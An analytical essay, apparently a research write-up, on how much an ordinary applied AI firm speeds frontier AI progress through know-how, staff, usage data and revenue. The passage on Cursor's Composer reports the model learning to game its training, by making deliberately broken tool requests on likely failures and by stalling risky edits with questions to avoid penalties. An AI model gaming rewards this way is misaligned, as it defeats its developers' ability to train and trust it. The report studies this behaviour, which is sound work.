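Quantization makes a model cheaper to run without making it more capable. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. To get down to 8 bits, an engineer marks 255 evenly spaced levels across the range of a group of parameters and stores only the number of the nearest level for each parameter. If the range runs from −1 to 1, a parameter of 0.3172 lands on the 40th level above zero, which the chip later reads as 0.3150. The model now fits in 70 gigabytes and usually answers faster, because chips spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory. The rounding errors tend to make its answers slightly worse.

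Storing intermediate results cuts costs without changing the answers. A language model writes one token at a time, and to choose each one it uses two lists of numbers (a "key" and a "value") computed for every earlier token. A naive program would recompute these for every new token, so writing a 1,000-token answer to a 1,000-token question would mean processing about 1.5 million tokens. A program that keeps them in memory processes about 2,000. Every serious developer already does this, so firms like Baseten compete on the details. They might reuse the stored results when thousands of requests begin with the same instructions, or shrink them so that more fit on a chip.

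These savings have limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that already runs at 50% efficiency, so tuning can at most double that figure.

Cheaper inference can still change how developers train their best models. Patel and Han, writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, note that developers train frontier models on up to 100 times more data than is most efficient for models of that size. They do so because a small model trained on more data is cheaper to run, both for customers and during reinforcement learning. If running models cost less, developers could afford to train larger ones.

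Fine-tuning a model to use tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, can directly raise its ability. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model is reading. Engineers can train the model on records of successful sessions or use reinforcement learning, and either method makes it better at choosing the right tool and recovering from errors. Replacing a large model with a small tuned one can also cut costs.

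Further training of this general kind has advanced the frontier. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came entirely from training that model further. But OpenAI had a frontier developer's chips and was trying to improve reasoning in general. An applied firm that trains a model to operate one shop's refund system mostly improves the model at handling refunds.

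Whether improving a known method counts as progress depends on the method. Training a model to use tools is progress in itself if the resulting model beats the best existing model at something. Quantization and reusing stored results contribute to progress only if a frontier developer adopts them and spends the savings on research or better models.

### Where gains in algorithmic efficiency come from

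In experiments, small refinements save less compute together than their separate savings would predict. Gundlach and colleagues, who showed that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, also changed one component of a small model at a time and recorded how much compute it needed to reach the same score. Most changes saved less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to the transformer, made training 7.9 times more efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. So if an applied firm measures a 20% saving from a trick, a frontier developer that already uses many other refinements may not save another 20% by adding it.

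The team then estimated how much the changes contributed at the amount of compute developers used in 2023. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more training data contributed another factor of 3.7. The smaller refinements they counted together contributed a factor of 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the budget rule supplied 88% of the total gain.

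The 352 figure is rough, because the experiments used at least ten thousand times less compute than the models it describes. Epoch AI criticised an earlier version of the work for extrapolating so far. But if the finding is even roughly right, much of what researchers have measured as algorithmic progress came from using a few known methods at ever larger scale. A company can make a lot of progress that way without inventing anything, but only with a frontier developer's budget.

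Patel and Han took a typical published model design and a typical public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient.

They warn against concluding that model design hardly matters. Many refinements were valuable because they made larger training runs possible, by keeping the calculations stable or stopping the chips from running out of memory. FlashAttention, published by academics in 2022, reorders the transformer's main calculation so that the chip moves less data in and out of slow memory. Training finishes sooner, but the number of arithmetic operations stays about the same, so efficiency measures that count operations don't capture the gain. An inference company's engineers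 do this kind of work every day, and it is the best reason to think that incremental engineering can matter to the frontier.

Private methods matter too, mostly for smaller models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the scores of 809 models on a broad exam-style benchmark, separating the effect of training compute from the effects of release date and developer. Compute explained 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models. Between early 2023 and late 2024, methods that spread across the industry improved performance as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute, while the compute behind the top-scoring model rose about 5,000-fold over the whole period.

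Among smaller models, some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. Microsoft was well ahead, probably in part because it trained its small Phi models on synthetic data. This suggests that an applied firm's private skill can be very valuable to the firm while doing little to advance the frontier. However, the data stop in March 2025, and the formula for compute leaves out reinforcement learning, which developers have since spent so much on.

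A small team can still invent something that frontier developers use. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 methods used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. The experiments behind about half of them would have fitted on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The inventors of the transformer used a single machine with eight older chips. Barnett counted only published experiments, so the total computing power used, including for failed experiments, was higher.

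Eight chips were enough to invent the transformer, even though its advantage depends heavily on scale, because a small team can find a good idea without being able to tell how good it is. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods may even look harmful in small tests. If an applied firm had such an idea, it might abandon it, while a frontier developer that heard about it could test it at full size. The idea would then be worth far more to the developer than to the firm that came up with it.

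Developing new methods is getting harder for small teams. Barnett found that the hardware used to do so has more than doubled each year, and on that trend a typical method would need about 1,000 H100s by 2028. AutoInference's entire $8 million would rent 1,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for less than three months at April's prices.

### Whether frontier developers already have it

Frontier developers have far more reason than applied firms to look for small savings. Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion answering customers' requests in the first half of 2026, so a method that cut this by 1% would have saved it about $24 million. A firm that spends $1 million a year on chips would save $5,000 over six months with the same method. Anthropic can afford several specialists for each such saving, and OpenAI has found a private method that halves the cost of serving some ChatGPT visitors.

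AI tools probably strengthen this advantage. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with research whose results are easy to check, such as work to make inference more efficient. An engineer can tell within minutes whether a change made a model faster. A frontier developer has plenty of chips and often has stronger models than it sells, so it should be able to search for such improvements better than its customers can.

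Developers are also ahead of what outsiders can see. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept o1 secret for ten months, according to *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026) by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. During those months, engineers at an applied firm may have been working on weaknesses that OpenAI's unreleased model had already overcome. Redwood thinks this gap has since shrunk because competition makes companies release models quickly.

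On the other hand, no developer invents most of what it uses. Of the 17 methods that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek had developed only five, and he thinks developers tend to cite their own work too often. The other 12 came from other groups' published papers, so they are evidence only that frontier developers learn from outsiders who publish.

Applied firms see things that developers don't, because their customers use models for work that nobody at OpenAI does and complain when the models fail. People around AI Dungeon noticed chain-of-thought prompting this way, and Cursor's feedback helped Anthropic improve Claude. Developers' staff may also be too confident in their own approach to notice a better one outside the company.

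Frontier developers probably already have most of what an applied firm learns about making models run or train more efficiently. They are less likely to know how insurance adjusters or contract lawyers actually use the models. That knowledge is valuable to a developer that wants to sell to insurers, but it does much less to improve the general abilities of its next model. Knowledge of how programmers use models is an exception, because better coding models help developers do their own research.

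### How private know-how gets out

Industrial secrets don't last long. In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, the economist Edwin Mansfield found that rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Details of how a new product or process worked leaked out within about a year.

A rival may know how something works long before it builds on it, and some rivals never do. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, a study of citations to scientific papers, found that the most common delay before one firm's science appeared in another firm's work was 3.3 years, compared with 4.8 years for technology.

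Ideas spread faster in AI than Mansfield found elsewhere. Several companies followed o1 within months, but o1 was a famous product from a leading developer, and every competitor wanted to know how it worked. Hardly anyone is trying to reconstruct the methods of a firm that automates dental appointments. If such a method leaked at the speed Mansfield found, frontier developers would already have replaced the model it was designed for.

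*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, draws on consultations with 20 experts and lists 44 ways to obtain secrets about AI methods. The report is about theft from frontier developers, but most of the routes would also work on an applied firm, whose security is probably weaker. The experts worried most about people. Staff give things away at conferences and parties, former employees remember what they worked on, and some of the most important ideas in AI are simple enough to pass on in one overheard phone call.

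The law does little to stop know-how from spreading when people change jobs. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) explains that confidentiality agreements and trade secret law can protect specific information, but not an employee's general knowledge and skill. An engineer can't take a former employer's code to OpenAI, but can remember which approaches failed. That could save the new team weeks of experiments.

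A firm's know-how can also spread through its suppliers. Baseten tunes models for many customers, and its engineers will get better at tuning with each one, even if they never repeat a confidential detail. A method that one customer paid for can become normal practice for all of them. Firms that rent a frontier model also have to send its developer their instructions and tool descriptions, so every request contains a good part of the firm's technique, though contracts limit what the developer may do with it.

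A rival can also learn by examining the product. How much it learns depends on what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call observability, or how far outsiders can detect a method from how a system behaves. A subscriber to a coding agent can watch it plan, search files and run tests, and then copy those steps, but would notice a better way of quantizing the underlying model only through a lower price or faster answers.

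Applied firms and smaller developers try harder to learn from frontier developers than frontier developers do to learn from them. Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that somebody sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to find out what made it so powerful. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay on how researchers measure efficiency, argues that most of the fall in the compute needed for each answer comes from distillation. If so, much of the efficiency that applied firms sell comes from the abilities of frontier models.

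### Where AI engineers move

AI staff have long moved towards a few large companies. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used about 535 million employment records to trace people leaving AI jobs between 2010 and 2022. The 10% of firms that hired the most of them received 55.8% of all such moves in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. In the United States, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's owner), Meta, Microsoft and Apple were at the centre of the network. In every industry outside technology, people in AI jobs moved to technology companies more often than their colleagues in other jobs did.

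These records end in 2022, before OpenAI and Anthropic grew large. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 research and advanced engineering staff for each one who left, according to figures from the data company Zeki that Fortune (2026) published in August. OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta 3. Google DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in mid-2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

Much of the movement is between frontier developers. Fortune (2025) reported that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1. These moves change which developer leads and may spread secrets among them, but they don't add people to the group. Since all four developers in Zeki's data gained staff overall, many of their new staff must have come from outside the group.

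Few of them seem to come from any particular applied firm. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, ranked the employers that supplied the most recruits to three developers:

| Developer | Largest sources, in order |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Google, Meta, Stripe, Microsoft, Amazon, Databricks |
| OpenAI | Google, Meta, Apple, Stripe, Statsig, Microsoft, Amazon, Databricks, Airbnb, Nvidia |
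| Google DeepMind | Other parts of Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Windsurf |

Nearly all of these are large companies. The exceptions, Statsig and Windsurf, are on the list because a developer took on many of their staff at once. Applied firms might still matter as a group, since a thousand firms that each sent one engineer would not appear in the ranking. But one more applied firm would probably send frontier developers very few people.

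### Buying whole teams

Windsurf sold a code editor much like Cursor's. OpenAI negotiated to buy the company for about $3 billion, but the talks failed. In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion for a licence to Windsurf's technology and hired its chief executive, Varun Mohan, and some of its researchers. Google took no stake in Windsurf, and Cognition bought what remained of the company a few days later.

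Google would hardly have paid so much for skills it already had in abundance, which is good evidence that frontier developers have something to learn from applied firms. But Google was also paying to catch up faster in a market where it was behind, and to keep the team away from OpenAI. The team went on to build Antigravity, a code editor that Google released that November, so the most visible result was a product rather than a better model.

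In August 2025 Anthropic hired the three founders and about a dozen staff of Humanloop, whose software helped businesses test their use of language models. Anthropic didn't buy Humanloop's technology, so it was paying only for the people and what they knew. Neither company published a price.

The following month OpenAI announced that it was buying Statsig for $1.1 billion in shares. Statsig makes software that lets a company try out a new feature on some of its users before releasing it to everyone. Its founder, Vijaye Raju, took charge of engineering for ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product, Codex. Statsig's experience probably made those products better and more profitable, but it had little to do with training models.

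An older deal shows how the same people can move back and forth between companies. Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer, left Google in 2021 and co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI. In August 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and hired Shazeer back, along with some of its researchers. Character.AI had trained its own models, so it was never a purely applied firm. Shazeer left Google again in July 2026, this time for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

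The hundreds of millions of dollars that founders collect in these deals may lead some engineers to start applied firms instead of taking jobs at frontier developers.

Purchases like these are rare among the thousands of applied firms, and the buyer isn't always a frontier developer. Fin had built a team of 60 AI researchers, one of the larger teams at an applied firm, and sold itself to Salesforce. If those researchers stay, their skills will improve Salesforce's customer-service software.

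### People whom the firm keeps from the frontier

Applied firms also employ people who might otherwise work for frontier developers. TalentProfile, a recruitment site, reports that people leaving OpenAI have gone to more than 150 companies, many of them small startups, and that OpenAI's average American employee stays about 16 months. Since 2023, only Anthropic, Meta, Google and Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by former OpenAI staff that trains its own models, have each hired more than 15 of them. Outside the big developers, OpenAI's former staff are spread thinly, and they take their knowledge to their new employers.

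Some staff return to frontier developers. Axios reports that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, left the company in the summer of 2026 and was reportedly rejoining OpenAI to work on AI that helps improve its successors. She was the fourth Thinking Machines co-founder to leave within a year.

Most of an ordinary applied firm's employees were never likely to work at a frontier developer. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) puts hiring in the technology industry at 75% of its pre-pandemic level, so many software engineers have fewer choices than before. Hiring them to build a calorie app takes staff away from frontier developers such as OpenAI only in the case of the few those developers would have wanted.

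Suppose a firm employs ten machine-learning engineers for three years. One of them would otherwise have spent those years at Anthropic, which hires a slightly weaker candidate instead. Afterwards, another of the ten uses the experience to get a job at Anthropic and is slightly better than the candidate who would otherwise have got it. If the two differences are the same size, Anthropic makes up its loss once the new engineer has worked there for three years, but the firm has slowed it a little in the meantime.

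Frontier developers gain overall only if the firm finds or trains people they would otherwise have missed. This is plausible, because developers can't easily spot talent in people who have never worked on AI, and a few years at a startup gives developers a work record to judge. It is less plausible if the founders have just left OpenAI, because the firm has then taken experienced people away from the frontier and would have to train several good engineers to make up for them.

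No published dataset separates applied firms from other employers, so nobody can say which effect is larger across the industry. The evidence suggests that, on balance, people move towards frontier developers, mostly from large technology companies, while technical know-how mostly moves away from them. For an ordinary applied firm, the net effect through staff and know-how is probably close to zero and could be positive or negative. It is more likely to be positive for a firm that works on coding agents or on running models efficiently, because frontier developers want those skills enough to buy whole teams.

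## Whether the firm's data improves frontier models

An applied firm's customers generate data that could help train models. For example, when a user of a calorie app photographs a bowl of pasta and corrects the app's estimate from 400 to 600 calories, the app's maker sees the correction. The developer of the underlying model sees only the photograph and the model's estimate. Such data speeds up frontier progress only if it is useful for training general models and reaches someone who trains them.

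### What a developer could do with the records

Usage logs contain customers' requests and the model's answers. A developer can find which requests are common and give its next model more practice at them. It can also pick out sessions that ended well, remove personal details and train the model to imitate those sessions by predicting their text.

A developer learns more from corrections. If an insurance clerk rewrites a letter that a model drafted, the developer can train on the clerk's version, or store both letters as a pair with the clerk's marked as better. With enough pairs, the developer can train a second model, called a reward model, to score new answers. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the main model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training gradually adjusts the main model towards higher scores.

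Failures take more work to use. If an agent refunds the wrong order, an engineer has to find out why and write similar cases for testing later models. The developer can then run several candidate models on this private test and release the one that does best.

To build a realistic practice task, an engineer copies the refund software, fills it with invented orders and writes a program that checks whether the right customer got the right sum. The model then practises the task many times through reinforcement learning. A private test with an automatic check is nearly identical to such a task, so a developer that obtains a firm's tests can often train on them.

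### How a keystroke becomes a reward

Cursor trains one of its models directly on what users accept and reject. The model, Tab, guesses a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the method with a simplified example in which Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

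0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p is above 25%. A model that maximises its reward will therefore show nothing when the user would probably ignore it.

Training then changes the model's parameters, θ, to raise the average reward, J. It uses the formula

∇J(θ) = E[∇log π(a | s, θ) × R(s, a)],

where s is the state of the user's code, a is what the model did, π is the probability the model gave to doing that, and R is the reward. For each suggestion, the training program works out which small change to the parameters would have made that suggestion more likely. It multiplies the change by the reward, so a rejection reverses its direction, and averages the results over a very large number of suggestions before updating the model.

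The formula works only with users' reactions to the current version of the model. After each update, Cursor has to release the new version and collect reactions to it, which took 1.5 to 2 hours in 2025. Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day, or roughly 30 million in that time.

This is a problem for a firm that rents its model. A firm using Claude collects reactions suited to training Claude but can't retrain it, while Anthropic, which can, usually doesn't see whether the firm's customers kept the answer. A developer could still learn from old corrections in other ways, such as by training a reward model on them, but the firm would have to hand them over.

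The technique is public. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open reproduction in which a code editor reports a rejection if the user does not press Tab within ten seconds.

### How much usage data helps

Cursor's retrained Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore. The product improved, but mostly because the model got better at choosing when to show nothing, which is weak evidence that it got better at programming.

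Cursor later used a similar method on Composer, its coding agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor gathers billions of tokens from user sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release. In a comparison on live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

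These are small gains for so much data. Jackson and colleagues call the signal noisy and say that training needs large batches to make progress. The model also learned to exploit flaws in its training. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, so the model learned to make broken requests on tasks it was likely to fail. At another point, Composer put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor found and fixed both problems, but they show that turning logs into a better model takes a lot of engineering.

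GitHub, whose Copilot competes with Cursor, reported a similar benefit from training on the sessions of Microsoft's own employees. It said users accepted more suggestions in several programming languages, but it did not publish the size of the increase.

None of these results shows how much less Cursor or GitHub would have gained from a tenth of the data. Returns probably diminish, at least for more records of the same kind, because halving the random error in an average takes four times as many records. A small firm, however, can have too little data to detect an improvement quickly. Suppose users kept 50% of an agent's edits and a new version raised that to 51.1%, a relative gain about the size of Cursor's. By the usual standards, the firm would need about 30,000 edits from each version to detect the improvement. If its customers made 1,000 edits a day, that would take two months, by which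 time the developer whose model it rents might have released a better one.

Usage data would help more if a shortage of good data were holding back the frontier. Cunningham and colleagues list this as one possible bottleneck, but also cite the opposing argument that most algorithmic progress lets developers get more out of the data they have. Usage data does show how real users behave, which developers find hard to simulate. Jackson and colleagues point out that simulating a programmer's computer is much easier than simulating the programmer, so a model that has practised only in simulations has had little experience of people changing their minds or describing a problem badly.

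Frontier developers have many users of their own. Anthropic sells Claude directly to individuals and companies, and its coding tool lets it see what programmers do after Claude answers. An applied firm's records are most useful where a developer has few direct users.

### What the contracts let through

The large developers treat personal and business accounts very differently. A firm that builds a product on a rented model normally has a business account.

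| Company | Personal or free use | Business or paid use, by default |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trains on it if the user allows this | No training |
| OpenAI | Trains on it unless the user opts out | No training |
| Google (Gemini API) | May use it to develop its products and AI | Does not use requests or answers to improve its products |
| GitHub (Copilot) | Trains on it unless the user opts out | No training on Business or Enterprise plans |

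Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (August 2025) let people on its Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether Anthropic trains on their data. If they agree, Anthropic keeps the data for five years. The change did not cover the API, the service through which applied firms use Claude. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes Anthropic's commercial contract: "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services."

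OpenAI trains on personal users' chats by default, according to its *What if I want to keep my history on*, but not on the data of business and API customers. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* rule out using paid requests to improve Google's products. Under the 2024 version, Google could use unpaid requests to develop its machine learning, and human reviewers could read them. So a founder testing a prototype on Google's free allowance could give Google more training data than a company that pays for millions of requests.

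GitHub began training on individual users' sessions by default on 24 April 2026. It may share the data with Microsoft, its owner, but does not share it with outside model providers, so OpenAI and Anthropic get none of it from GitHub even when Copilot users choose their models.

Business customers can choose to share their Claude Code sessions with Anthropic by joining its Development Partner Program. Anthropic may train on the sessions and keeps them for up to two years, according to its *About the Development Partner Program*. The program excludes API requests unrelated to Claude Code, so an insurance startup that joined would share its engineers' coding sessions but none of its customers' claims. Purchases through Amazon's and Google's cloud services are excluded too, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. Customers can also report an answer to Anthropic with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down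 button.

OpenAI accepts much more, including a firm's tests, fine-tuning examples and ordinary API traffic, which it may use to train and evaluate models, according to its *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*. In return, eligible firms get up to 1 million free tokens a day on large models and 10 million on small ones, and OpenAI runs up to seven of their shared tests a week at no charge. The offer is good evidence that OpenAI wants this data. But a firm that shared only its full free allowance would take about 250 years to send a trillion tokens, whereas SpaceX trained Grok 4.5 on trillions from Cursor. A few hundred such firms could together send a trillion in a year, so the scheme may matter in total even though each firm adds almost nothing.

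The firm's promises to its own customers can also block sharing. OpenAI requires firms to confirm that they have permission to share the data and asks them to leave out confidential material. Zed, which makes a code editor, promises its users that the companies behind its hosted models will not train on their content. Under Cursor's looser *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, prompts from users who turn off its privacy mode may go to the provider whose model they picked, unless they opened their account before 15 October 2025. Baseten and other firms that run models for Cursor may also temporarily store those users' requests to improve their own performance.

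Policies may not describe everything a company collects. In July 2026 a security researcher found that an earlier coding tool from Musk's AI company, also called Grok Build, uploaded users' whole code repositories even with the "Improve the model" setting off, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Elon Musk's xAI is facing backlash*. In one test the model needed about 192 kilobytes of data, but the tool uploaded 5.1 gigabytes. The uploads don't show that anyone trained on the code. The Information reported that Cursor's staff separately looked into whether customers' confidential data had reached SpaceX for training.

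Early testers give developers less data but more judgment. A firm that tries an unreleased model can tell the developer where it fails while there is still time to fix it, as Cursor did for Anthropic in 2025. It can do this without sending any customer's records. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* bar most customers from using preview products commercially, with exceptions for certain models, so testers not covered by an exception can report only on their own trials. One clear report of a repeated mistake could be more useful than a large file of logs, but developers have many testers, and a second report of the same mistake adds little.

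### Mechanize and the edge of the question

Three employees of Epoch AI left in 2025 to found Mechanize, which makes simulated workplaces, tests and training data for AI developers. Its founders wanted to enable the full automation of the economy. They argued that current models were unreliable and could not carry out long plans, and that models could learn to overcome these weaknesses by practising realistic jobs through reinforcement learning.

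Mechanize could use only published methods, publish nothing and still speed up frontier AI development, because developers buy its product to train models. It is therefore not an applied firm. A calorie app's customers want to know what they ate, and any help the app gives to AI research is a side effect. The distinction depends on what customers do with the product, so one company can have both kinds of business. A customer-service firm that sold its old cases to OpenAI as practice tasks would be an applied firm with a sideline in training data. Cursor stopped being an applied firm altogether when it announced that it and SpaceX's AI unit were training a much larger model from scratch with their "combined data and training techniques".

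Critics of Mechanize said that it would bring powerful AI closer. Its defenders replied that the company might fail, and that AI has many separate capabilities, so improving a chess program, for example, does not bring dangerous AI closer. That is a fair point about chess, but Mechanize wants to automate all jobs, and one critic doubted that anyone could do so without also speeding up AI research, which is itself a job.

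Mechanize's work is replaceable too, since developers can build practice tasks themselves, as Cursor and SpaceX did for Grok 4.5. But Mechanize's work enters training directly, whereas an applied firm's data is used only if contracts and privacy settings allow it and the developer considers it good enough.

### Whether tests alone speed development

A firm might speed up AI progress just by measuring it. With a good test, developers can find a weakness they had missed, compare possible fixes and compete for the best score. One critic makes a similar argument about METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. The critic argues that people who think carefully about what advanced AI will look like give everyone else a plan to follow, and that METR speeds up AI more than its leader believes. Others reply, about safety researchers generally, that this mattered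 more when few people in the field took AGI seriously, and that developers now pursue it without prompting.

A developer can know about a weakness without knowing how to fix it. Every developer already knows that agents go wrong on long tasks, so another test of long tasks would mostly confirm it. A developer can also raise a model's benchmark score without making the model generally better, as Grok 4.5's accidental advantage on Cursor's benchmark showed. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as doing well on benchmarks of AI research, from the broad abilities that most paid work requires, and the narrow ones can improve without the broad ones.

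Most applied firms also keep their tests private, since a good test helps them choose the cheapest adequate model before their competitors do. A private test affects frontier models only if the firm shares it, or if a developer loses enough sales to ask why. Tests probably do push developers to improve their models in specialist fields where they have no experts of their own, but the improvement is mostly limited to those fields.

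### Which firms send useful data

An ordinary applied firm on a paid account sends frontier developers almost nothing they are allowed to train on. A firm that runs its own open-weight model sends them even less. Intercom, for example, used its service records to train its own model, Apex.

Coding tools have the most useful records, but how much those records add depends on who receives them. OpenAI and Anthropic already have millions of coding sessions from their own users, so they would have learned less from Cursor's logs than SpaceX did, since SpaceX had few customers.

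Each record from a firm in a field such as insurance or law could be more useful to a developer, because the developer sees less of that work directly. But these firms' customers are also the most likely to forbid sharing records. Such a firm can usually share only a description of what went wrong, or a test built from invented cases.

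## How large the effect of one firm is

An ordinary applied firm sends frontier developers little know-how, few staff and almost no data they are allowed to train on, so it affects them mainly through the money it pays them. Two published models help estimate how much sooner AI advances arrive because of that money. One estimates how much extra spending each dollar of revenue causes, and the other describes how revenue, research and better AI reinforce one another.

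### From a subscription to a developer's spending

In 2025 a donor to AI safety charities worked out how much to give to make up for the harm of their Claude subscription, believing that revenue helps AI companies build dangerous systems sooner. Startups that year were typically valued at about 7 times their yearly revenue, so the donor assumed that an extra dollar of revenue adds about $7 to an AI company's valuation. Such companies tend to raise new capital worth 5% to 20% of their valuation and then spend it. On these figures, an extra dollar of revenue leads to between 35 cents and $1.40 of extra spending.

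The multiple of 7 is a compromise. Investors may care only about AI's future earnings, in which case current revenue adds hardly anything to the valuation. But Anthropic had recently raised money at a valuation of 36 times its revenue. In May 2026 it raised about $1.40 for each dollar of annualised revenue, which matches the top of the donor's final range.

The donor then divided the extra spending by the $66 billion that frontier AI companies might spend in 2026, and multiplied the result by the cost of cancelling out all the harm those companies do. To estimate that cost, the donor assumed that people working on AI safety spend $30 million to $100 million a year and that 10 to 100 times as much would be enough. The mean answer was 87 cents of donations for every dollar spent on a subscription, and the median was 6 cents. The mean is much higher because a few unlikely combinations of inputs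 produce very large answers.

Neither figure measures how much a subscription speeds up AI. If safety charities became twice as effective, the 87 cents would fall to about 43, but the subscription would speed up AI as much as before. The model is more useful without its last step. If the company raises 10% of its valuation, someone who pays $240 a year causes about $170 of extra spending, which is one part in 400 million of $66 billion. If progress were proportional to spending, a year's subscription would bring later advances forward by about a twelfth of a second.

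Even that is probably too high for 2026, because the $66 billion forecast was too low. OpenAI alone had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute that year, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* (2026). The model also counts only the money that revenue attracts from investors, not the subscriber's own dollar, and it doesn't separate spending on research from spending on customers.

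### How revenue and better AI reinforce each other

Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI earns its developer more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which in turn produce better AI. They consider it self-evident that this loop exists for a single AI company. It can also run through a whole economy if AI makes the economy richer, but so far that version looks weak. In a survey they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

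They measure each link in a loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an outcome caused by a one percent change in an input. The strength of the whole loop is the product of these elasticities, because each link acts on whatever the previous one passed on. Suppose a 1% gain in ability brings in 0.8% more revenue, each 1% of extra revenue buys 1% more chips, and each 1% of extra chips adds 0.5% to ability. The original gain then produces a further gain of

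0.8 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.4%.

The next round adds 0.16%, and all the rounds together turn the 1% gain into about 1.67%. If one link were zero, there would be no second round. If the product of the links were greater than one, each round would be bigger than the last, and progress would keep accelerating without further outside contribution.

One applied firm's payments strengthen this loop slightly. As a group, applied firms also help turn better models into revenue. If nobody built products on Claude, a better Claude would earn Anthropic less.

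Cunningham and colleagues do not quantify this loop, partly because they expect it to be slow and partly because nobody has good estimates of its links. They also remark that AI developers fund most of their spending with money raised on investors' expectations rather than with current revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, however, Anthropic's revenue covered about 97% of its operating costs.

They calibrate only the loop in which AI systems help do AI research. They assume that 1% more research effort eventually yields 1% more algorithmic efficiency, because both have grown roughly threefold a year. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. On these assumptions, progress would keep accelerating on its own if one extra point on the index raised research productivity by 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one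 point higher than Opus 4.7.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI was giving engineers little measurable help, and Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of it. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the gain, but they expect the loop to strengthen. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

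If AI makes researchers more productive, an applied firm's money buys more research, but so does everyone else's, and the firm's share of the total stays the same. That share is therefore the best starting point for estimating the firm's effect.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm pays Anthropic $10 million a year. This is a large customer. Only about 250 had paid that much in the year to September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). An estimate of the firm's effect needs five assumptions:

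1. Anthropic earns $68 billion a year, which is its third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion multiplied by four.
2. Half of the firm's payment is counterfactual.
3. Anthropic is one of three equally important frontier developers, so a 1% increase in its research inputs raises the total by a third of 1%.
4. Research inputs, chiefly chips and researchers, follow revenue one for one. If revenue rises by 1%, so do they.
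5. The pace of progress follows research inputs with an elasticity of 1, so 1% more inputs make progress 1% faster.

The firm's $10 million is 0.0147% of Anthropic's revenue. Halving that and dividing by three gives 0.00245%. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so

(10 million ÷ 68 billion) × ½ × ⅓ × 526,000 ≈ 13 minutes.

Each year of the firm's spending would bring AI progress forward by about 13 minutes. A calorie app that paid Anthropic $50,000 a year would bring it forward by four seconds.

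A customer that supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue, as each of its two largest did in 2025, would have an effect of

0.12 × ½ × ⅓ × 365 ≈ 7 days.

At Anthropic's current size, that customer would have to pay about $8 billion a year.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

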